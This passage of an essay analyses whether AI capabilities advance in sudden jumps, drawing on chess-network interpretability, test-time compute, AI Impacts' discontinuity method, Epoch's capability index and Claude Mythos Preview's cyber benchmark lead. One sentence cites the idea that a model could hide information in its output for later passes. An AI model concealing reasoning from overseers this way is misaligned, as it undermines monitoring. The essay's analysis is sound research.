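In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero with its tree search switched off. The network has 15 layers and evaluates each position once. They chose 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker version didn't, so that look-ahead was likely to matter. A typical puzzle requires the player to sacrifice a piece, let the opponent capture it and then play the decisive move.

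If the network looks ahead to that move, information about the move should be stored somewhere inside it. Jenner and colleagues replaced the network's internal numbers for one square at a time with those from a slightly altered position. Replacing the numbers for the square where the player's second move would land had an unusually large effect. In the tenth layer, the average effect would lower the probability of the correct first move from 50 percent to 13 percent. Even the most influential of the remaining squares had, on average, less than a third of that effect on the log odds.

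They also found an attention head that often carries information from the square of the later move to the square of the first one. Setting one value in that head to zero, out of about 1.5 million attention values in the network, could reduce the probability of the correct move from 50 to 18 percent or less in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A simple probe could read the player's second move from the network with 92 percent accuracy.

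These tests show that the network uses information about future moves, but not that it compares different lines of play, and they used only puzzles in which it had already found the right line. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one sequence, though how much it does so varies greatly with the position.

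The network's look-ahead can work without determining which move it plays. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles that the network gets wrong and concludes that learned preferences can override its look-ahead. If so, a little further training that weakened such a preference might let the network use an ability it already had, as fine-tuning can in language models.

These findings don't transfer straightforwardly to language models. In both games, each square has its own place in the network, so researchers could guess where to look for a plan and check what they found against the moves that followed. A language model's plan might concern anything, and nobody knows what form to look for. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. But the chess network managed some look-ahead with 15 layers and no loop, so the lack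 of a loop is not a reason to be confident that a model can't look ahead.

### Thinking in text

Language models can also get around their fixed depth by writing out their reasoning. Each token a model writes becomes part of the input to its next pass, so a model that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning runs its layers 1,000 times in sequence and can keep intermediate results in the text. Researchers call this written reasoning a chain of thought. Users first asked for it in their prompts, and developers now train "reasoning models" to produce it without being asked.

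Millidge foresaw that a model might search across passes by hiding extra information in its output for later passes to use. He expected this to be hard to learn from ordinary text prediction, but noted that a scratchpad makes it much easier because it is meant for passing information forward.

Addition shows why the extra passes help. 4,567 + 5,432 is 9,999, but 4,567 + 5,433 is 10,000, so changing the last digit of one number can change every digit of the answer. A model that answers directly writes the leading digit first, so it must work out all the carries in one pass. If the model reasons in writing, it can add one column at a time from the right, which is easy, and then write the answer.

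Without written steps, the ability to add three-digit numbers appeared only in larger models. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) reports 8 percent accuracy for a model with 13 billion parameters and 80 percent for one with 175 billion. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a different kind of jump, in which models improved sharply at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step, rather than gradually as they grew.

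The jump in addition performance came from prompting the model to work step by step and using more test-time compute, without any new training. It resembles the jump in a game program's performance when search is switched on. An evaluator who had tested only direct answers would have missed the improvement. Very long sums are still hard because small error rates compound over many columns.

### Many attempts and a checker

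A developer can also use test-time compute by having a model attempt the same problem many times and keeping an answer that passes a check. Suppose each try is independent and has a 1 percent chance of success, and the checker makes no mistakes. The chance of solving the problem within k tries, called pass@k, is then about 10 percent for ten tries and about 63 percent for a hundred.

The second tenfold increase adds far more than the first, as happened with the million-code lock. This is the kind of jump that Millidge's argument leads one to expect from a direct optimizer, although an amortized model produced every attempt. A mixed set of problems smooths it out, as the mixed chess positions did:

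| Tries per problem | One problem with a 1 percent chance per try | Average over four problems, with chances of 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 percent | 3 percent |
| 10 | 10 percent | 19 percent |
| 100 | 63 percent | 43 percent |
| 1,000 | almost 100 percent | 68 percent |
| 10,000 | almost 100 percent | 91 percent |

The average rises by about 16 to 25 points at every step. Scores on a benchmark with questions of widely varying difficulty will therefore tend to rise steadily with more sampling, even though performance on a particular problem may jump suddenly.

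The result also depends heavily on the checker. Suppose it accepts every correct answer but also 1 percent of wrong ones. Wrong answers are 99 times as common as correct ones, so about half of the accepted answers are wrong. If the developer uses the first accepted answer, it will be correct 43 percent of the time with a hundred tries, and only about half the time with unlimited tries. Without a checker, the developer can take the most common answer, which helps only if the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one.

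How reliably an answer can be checked depends on the field. A proof assistant rarely accepts a bad proof, and a test suite catches many bugs in a program, but nothing comparable exists for a business strategy. Large jumps from repeated sampling are therefore more likely in mathematics and programming, and in attempts to break into a computer, where success is usually obvious.

### What o3 gained from more compute

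In December 2024, ARC Prize published results for OpenAI's reasoning model o3 at two levels of compute. The test was ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples. On puzzles that ARC Prize had not published, o3 scored 75.7 percent with six attempts per puzzle and 87.5 percent with 1,024 attempts, which used about 172 times as much compute.

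The 172-fold increase in compute roughly halved the error rate. That increase is about 7.4 doublings, so each doubling added only 1.6 percentage points on average. Two measurements aren't enough to tell whether the score rose steadily with compute or jumped at some point, but the lower-compute setting already achieved most of the score.

The larger jump was between models. GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier, scored about 5 percent, and OpenAI's first reasoning models came in between. Plotted against calendar time, that is a very rapid rise. Its cause is harder to identify, because o3 differed from GPT-4o in its training as well as in how long it reasoned. OpenAI had also trained the tested version on part of the benchmark's public examples. (ARC-AGI-3, a later benchmark in the series, belongs to the record of more recent models.)

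Two broader assessments make a good case that reasoning matters, but they also don't isolate how much another tenfold increase in test-time compute would improve a given model's performance. An October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) called training models to reason step by step "highly effective" and noted that the best ones had reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Bengio and colleagues found that letting models use more compute for intermediate steps had led to particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science.

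### Training on the results of reasoning

A developer can run a long computation at test time and then train the network on the output. This is distillation, the loop that DragonGod described for hybrid systems. Bengio and colleagues report that developers trained recent reasoning models on millions of model-generated chains of reasoning with verifiable steps.

Suppose a developer has a model that solves each of 1,000 problems 1 percent of the time. A hundred tries per problem yield about 1,000 correct solutions, covering roughly 630 of the problems. The developer trains the model on these solutions, and its success rate on similar problems rises to 10 percent. The model now does slightly better with ten tries than it previously did with a hundred. With a hundred tries it almost never fails, so the developer repeats the process on harder problems, where the trained model's success rate is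 perhaps 1 percent.

Someone who gave each version one try would see a tenfold improvement after one round of training. The developer would have expected this, because before that round the model could already reach the same level with ten tries. Performance at high test-time compute is therefore a useful leading indicator of what the next model may do with less compute. AlphaGo Zero improved in the same way.

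If the model never solves a problem, however many times it tries, though, the loop gives it no solution to learn from. Bengio and colleagues add that when nobody can verify the answers, training a model on its own output risks "model collapse", in which errors accumulate from one generation to the next.

### How to classify a reasoning model

A reasoning model is arguably a direct optimizer, because it spends compute on the problem at hand and tries another approach when one fails. Millidge described step-by-step prompting as drawing out a very basic form of direct optimization. But the definition requires a search for the option that scores best on an objective. Nobody has shown that a model does this when it writes a chain of thought, and it may stop at the first answer that looks right.

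The opposing argument is that a reasoning model is an amortized agent that has learned to deliberate. The same learned function produces every token, including those in "wait, that can't be right". Bush and colleagues point to DeepSeek-R1, a language model that learned to reason, and to correct its own reasoning, mainly through reinforcement learning. On this view, going back to check a step is a habit that training rewarded, like the Sokoban agent's walking in circles. The habit would be most reliable on problems like those in training, and extra time would not help if the model never produced the approach a problem needs.

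This second description seems better supported for the network alone, because it explains why reasoning ability depends so much on training and doesn't assume an internal score that nobody has found. But few people use the network alone. *Agentic Large Language Models* defines an agentic language model as the model plus a "harness", a program that repeatedly calls it to reason, act and observe the result. If the harness also generates several candidates and keeps the one that passes the most tests, the whole system is a hybrid like AlphaZero.

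Researchers can measure how much of a hybrid system's ability is amortized by keeping its weights fixed and varying the compute it uses to answer. If it scores 70 percent when it answers at once and 74 percent after long reasoning, its ability is mostly amortized, and Millidge's argument applies to it fairly well. If the scores are 10 and 74 percent, most of its ability depends on computation at the time of asking. Forecasts of its performance then have to account for how much compute users might buy, which can increase a hundredfold in an afternoon.

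A reader of Millidge's post asked how to classify a system that solves a problem by writing a program to solve it, a case that fits none of the labels easily. A language model that can't find its way through a maze of 10,000 rooms may still be able to write a short search program that can. While the model is learning to write such a program, bugs keep its score on large mazes near zero. Once the program works, the model's score rises at once on mazes of almost any size. The model is still amortized, but it now has a direct optimizer that it wrote itself.

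## Whether jumps appear in the record of AI progress

Experiments can follow a single skill in a single network, but governments and safety teams have to deal with the systems AI companies release. To look for jumps among those releases, researchers need a record of progress by date and a rule for measuring departures from the trend.

### Progress measured in years

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop, applied such a rule to technologies from bridges to explosives in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015). For each advance, the researchers calculated how many years the earlier trend would have taken to reach the same level, then subtracted the years that had actually passed. In their example, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new invention raises it to 800, which would have taken a hundred years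 at the earlier rate. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

AI Impacts called a discontinuity substantial if it represented at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and large if it represented at least a hundred. It called a discontinuity robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to stand well outside it. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* keeps the old trend after one unusually fast advance, but generally starts a new and steeper one after two in a row. A lasting acceleration therefore produces a discontinuity or two at the start and then counts as ordinary progress.

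The researchers examined 38 trends and found 88 substantial discontinuities in 20 of them. Ten events produced discontinuities that were both large and robust. The researchers estimated that these accounted for 14 percent of total progress in an average trend. These figures are closer to an upper bound than to a typical rate, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps.

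Two of their cases show that the size of a jump depends on the choice of curve and metric. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if they had been following a steeper, hyperbolic curve. Nuclear weapons brought roughly 7,000 years of progress in energy per unit of weight, but no clear progress in energy per dollar.

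The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, raised the record speed for carrying a military payload across the ocean to a level that the earlier trend would have taken another 351 years to reach. Aircraft had been getting faster for years, but their speed didn't count towards this record until one could fly far enough. Similarly, some language-model abilities don't show up in test scores until the model's loss falls below a threshold.

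### Chess, image recognition and Go

AI Impacts found no discontinuity of ten years or more in the two AI trends it examined. One was the rating of the best chess program between 1984 and 2018. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found a four-year discontinuity in 2008, but progress was otherwise very regular. *performance trends in ai* (srconstantin, 2017) links the discontinuity to a jump in hardware. Rybka, the program behind it, used tree search and no deep learning.

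Rybka is the closest example in this record to a pure direct optimizer that jumped. But if hardware caused the jump, it was like the invented laboratory's jump in year 4, where the improvement was sudden when measured against the date but perhaps quite steady when measured against the amount of search.

The other trend was image recognition, where a neural network called AlexNet won a well-known competition in 2012 by a wide margin. AI Impacts could compare it only with the two previous years of the competition, which are too few to establish a trend. Ten years is also a very high threshold in a field that changes quickly. srconstantin, who judged the graphs without such a threshold, called deep learning a discontinuous advance in speech recognition but saw little departure from trend in language processing. Speech recognizers of that period were largely amortized, so the speech recognition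 result is weak evidence against the idea that amortized systems don't jump.

The best-known candidate for such a jump is AlphaGo. Yudkowsky argues that it contained very little new technology and still broke the trend in Go. He says the earlier techniques it built on were incremental, but plotting them by playing strength would not give a smooth curve. His argument is quoted in *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki.

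How far ahead of the trend AlphaGo was depends on whose forecast one uses. In its paper, DeepMind described the result as a feat that people had thought was at least a decade away. But in 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the existing trend and predicted superhuman play within four years, which was off by only a year or two. Progress then slowed, so the same method would probably have given a later date in 2015.

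The Future of Life Institute's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* points out that deep learning was already improving Go programs before AlphaGo, and that AlphaGo ran on unusually powerful hardware. Its largest version used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, so some of its lead over earlier programs came from extra compute.

AI Impacts has not settled whether AI progress has included sudden jumps. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner level to superhuman play, which they reached in 2017. Progress was slow overall, but most of it could still have come in the last two years. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* mentions a claim that AlphaZero was a discontinuity in the ability of one system to play several games. AI Impacts researchers had not investigated the claim,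 and they wondered whether anyone had previously put much effort into building such a system.

AlphaGo was probably a jump in calendar time, putting computer Go a few years ahead of its previous trend. Because it combined learned networks with tree search, it provides little evidence about whether amortized or direct optimization is more prone to jumps. AlphaGo Zero improved smoothly during training, but even that improvement would look sudden in a public record with one entry every few months.

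AI Impacts was not convinced that AI was more likely than other technologies to make a large jump on the way to human-level ability, but it considered the question open. Its researchers doubted the argument from human evolution, which Soares also makes. Evolution was not selecting for the things humans now excel at, so a process that did select for them might have produced weaker human-like minds along the way. They also rejected the argument that AI is special because it can be copied. A company can run a new system on many machines, but those machines were usually already running a system that was only slightly worse.

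### An index for models that outgrow their tests

Frontier models, the most capable of their time, improve so fast that a benchmark can go from nearly impossible to nearly solved within a year or two. No single benchmark gives a long record, so Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines the results of dozens of them into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a mathematics index built on the same principle:

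P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply success on that question depends on ability. Epoch finds the values that best fit all the known results together, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

With invented difficulties of 120 and 150, and a = 0.2 for both tests, the formula gives these scores:

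| Ability | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 88 percent | 2 percent |
| 140 | 98 percent | 12 percent |
| 150 | almost 100 percent | 50 percent |
| 160 | almost 100 percent | 88 percent |

Ability rises by 10 points at each step, but the hard test shows gains of 10, 38 and 38 points. The index is useful for detecting jumps because it removes this distortion. However, it averages over many skills, so a jump in one may barely move it.

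### A faster slope since 2024

Epoch AI reported in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on the index grew by roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before. This implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year.

A change of slope gives people more time to notice than a jump does, although it matters more in the long run. A forecaster who expected the index to rise 8 points a year when the real rate had risen to 15 would have been wrong by about half a point after one month and 7 points after a year. If the index had instead jumped by 7 points and then continued at the old rate, the forecaster's error would have been 7 points on the first day and stayed there.

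Epoch's April 2026 report found signs of both a one-off jump and faster progress with reasoning models. Its researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress, then compared how well each curve predicted results up to six months beyond the data used to fit it. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for earlier models, did best on three measures: the general index, the mathematics index and the time horizon. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. The evaluation organization METR defines the time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time.

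The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and developers probably haven't trained them for such conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of earlier WeirdML data, so it could have missed a change.

This is the best evidence of a general jump among frontier models, and it coincides with the spread of test-time reasoning. But several smoothly accelerating curves, which contain no jump, fitted almost as well. Epoch also notes that developers began to use more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more test-time compute within the same few months. The three measures that sped up focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers.

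### Claude Mythos Preview

The main candidate for a jump by a single model is Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced it on April 7, 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6, and offered it only to organizations in Project Glasswing, a programme to find and fix flaws in important software.

Anthropic has its own version of the capabilities index, which includes benchmarks that aren't public. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a straight line to the scores of eight of its earlier models, ending with Opus 4.6. The line rises 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the line, which puts it roughly five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, scored 1.0 point above the line, which is within the normal variation.

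Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview describes the same departure as a change in slope, and the result depends heavily on where the new slope begins. If it begins at Opus 4.5, progress sped up from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. If it begins at Opus 4.6, progress sped up from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a ratio of 4.28. A gain of 5.8 points adds about 35 points a year to a slope measured over two months, but about 16 over the four and a half months since Opus 4.5. Neither ratio is a good basis for a forecast, because one exceptional model accounts for most of both.

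The evidence is stronger in one field, cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks from that field into a separate index and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

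Epoch's index mostly measures exploit development, turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch found much less evidence of a jump in discovering flaws. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organizations were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free model use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for as much searching. In the heavily checked code of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

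Anthropic also let people test an earlier checkpoint of the model, which was close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability. The version it gave to Glasswing partners was much stronger. The model therefore passed through intermediate levels of ability, which Anthropic's engineers could have measured during training, though outsiders saw at most two of these levels.

### Explanations for the lead

The simplest explanation for Mythos Preview's departure from the trend is its size. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, argues that the model fits the trend once one allows for both its size and the time that had passed. On this view, the trend broke because Anthropic succeeded in training a larger model usefully. Opus 4.7 is near the trend line, which fits this explanation well if it is a smaller model. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as Opus, which the writer Benjamin Todd, in *Are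 the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, takes as a sign that it was about five times as large. If so, Anthropic brought forward gains that would otherwise have come later, and can't keep increasing size at that rate.

In a passage that thezvi quotes, Anthropic credits the gains it could identify to human research and says earlier models gave no significant help. It withheld the details, so outsiders can't tell how much the research contributed beyond making a larger model work.

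Others have suggested that AI sped up Anthropic's research. Anthropic staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but the poll was informal, and the model couldn't have helped to create itself. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, estimated that the real figure was closer to 1.6. Research also needs compute, so Todd calculates that this would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast, which is far too little to explain the lead.

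The choice of benchmarks may explain part of the apparent jump. The technologist Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch's public scale and compared them with those of other companies' models. By that comparison, Anthropic had moved from behind OpenAI to narrowly ahead, so the industry as a whole had not sped up. Greenblatt questioned whether the conversion was meaningful. A reader of Todd's article pointed out that Anthropic's chart and Naam's use the same underlying data, so Naam's chart isn't independent evidence that Mythos Preview was on trend.

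thezvi accepts the comparison but thinks Claude models should be compared with one another, since they share the same relative weaknesses on the index. Both comparisons seem useful, but for different purposes. Somebody who wants to know how quickly one company's next model might improve should look at Anthropic's line, which Mythos Preview clearly broke. Somebody who wants to know what the best available model can do should look at the whole industry, where the departure was small or absent.

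People also dispute whether the hacking gains were sudden. Scott Alexander, quoted by thezvi, notes that scores on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, rose from 17 to 100 percent over eighteen months. He argues that a threshold can make any steady progress look abrupt. thezvi replies that some thresholds are what people care about, much as Snell and colleagues argued about all-or-nothing tasks. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a whole network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

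### What later models did to the trend

The general index shows no sign that Mythos Preview began a period of faster progress, in which later models should have pulled further above the earlier trend line. In *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Epoch scored OpenAI's September model at 167, compared with 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025. That is a gain of about 16 points a year, close to the 14 points a year that Epoch estimated in September for the trend since late 2024.

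Todd cites an unofficial estimate of 161 for Mythos Preview on Epoch's scale, which he says is probably a little high. A rise from 161 in April to 167 in early September is again about 15 points a year. At 67 points a year, the rise over those five months would have been about 27 points instead of 6. The two versions of the index aren't identical, but the difference between them is too small to explain that gap.

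Anthropic's next model of this class, Claude Mythos 5, followed in June. Epoch describes it as only modestly better at cyber tasks. On CyScenarioBench, which requires carrying out attacks from beginning to end, it succeeded in 36.7 percent of runs, compared with 29.2 percent for Mythos Preview and 16.6 percent for the smaller Claude Opus 4.8.

Mythos Preview looks like a one-off gain of several months in Anthropic's own models, larger in exploit development than in other areas, and followed by progress at about the usual rate. This is a jump by the definition used here, but five months is too small to count as even a moderate discontinuity in AI Impacts' collection. It could still matter a great deal to a company that had planned to spend those months repairing its software.

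### ARC-AGI-3

Scores rose much more sharply on one benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, which puts an AI system in unfamiliar interactive environments and requires it to work out the rules. Humans can do this in all of the environments. The ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, and in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported a best score of 0.50 percent, by Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent in July. On September 3, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness, the result comparable with the other scores.

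Under AI Impacts' rules, the July result could not count as a discontinuity, because a trend needs at least two earlier points and the test had been out for only four months. Whether the September result counts depends on the curve fitted to the earlier scores. A straight line through the March and July scores predicts about 40 percent for September, and GPT-6 Astra scored far above that. But the formula for the index suggests converting each score to odds, the ratio of success to failure, and these roughly tripled every month between March and July. At that rate, the September score would have been about 65 percent, slightly above the actual score.

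Even on this second view, progress was very fast. The odds rose more than 300-fold in under six months, a period in which the general index would normally have risen by six or seven points. In the invented table above, that gain multiplies the odds on any test by about four. So either success on ARC-AGI-3 depends unusually sharply on general ability, or developers improved their systems much faster on this kind of task than on most others. Steady growth in the general index therefore gives little reason to rule out surprises on a new kind of task.

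The same model scored 99.9 percent on the same day with another harness, which used features OpenAI designed for managing the model's context (the text it works with at any moment). The model had no further training to account for the 37-point difference. The gain resembles that from switching on search in a chess program, although managing context better isn't necessarily search.

### Learning and reasoning in the same systems

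The record can't show whether its jumps came mainly from search, which would support Millidge's argument, or mainly from learned functions, which would weaken it. Every recent model here combines a trained network with written reasoning, usually inside a harness, and developers often change all three between versions.

Mythos Preview scored 86.9 percent on BrowseComp, a test of finding information online, compared with 83.7 percent for Opus 4.6, and used about a fifth as many tokens. This suggests that the gain came from a better network rather than longer reasoning. But each token cost five times as much, so if price reflects computation, the two models used about the same amount of test-time compute. The gain is also small and comes from a single test, and the larger gains in exploit development may have a different source.

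AI companies generally don't publish how much compute they used to train their models, so outsiders can't check whether Mythos Preview performed better than a scaling law would predict for its training compute or simply used more compute. Companies also don't usually report scores at a series of test-time compute budgets with the weights held fixed, the way Jones and Braun did for board games. Without both kinds of data, outsiders can't tell whether a sudden rise in published scores came from amortized learning or direct optimization.
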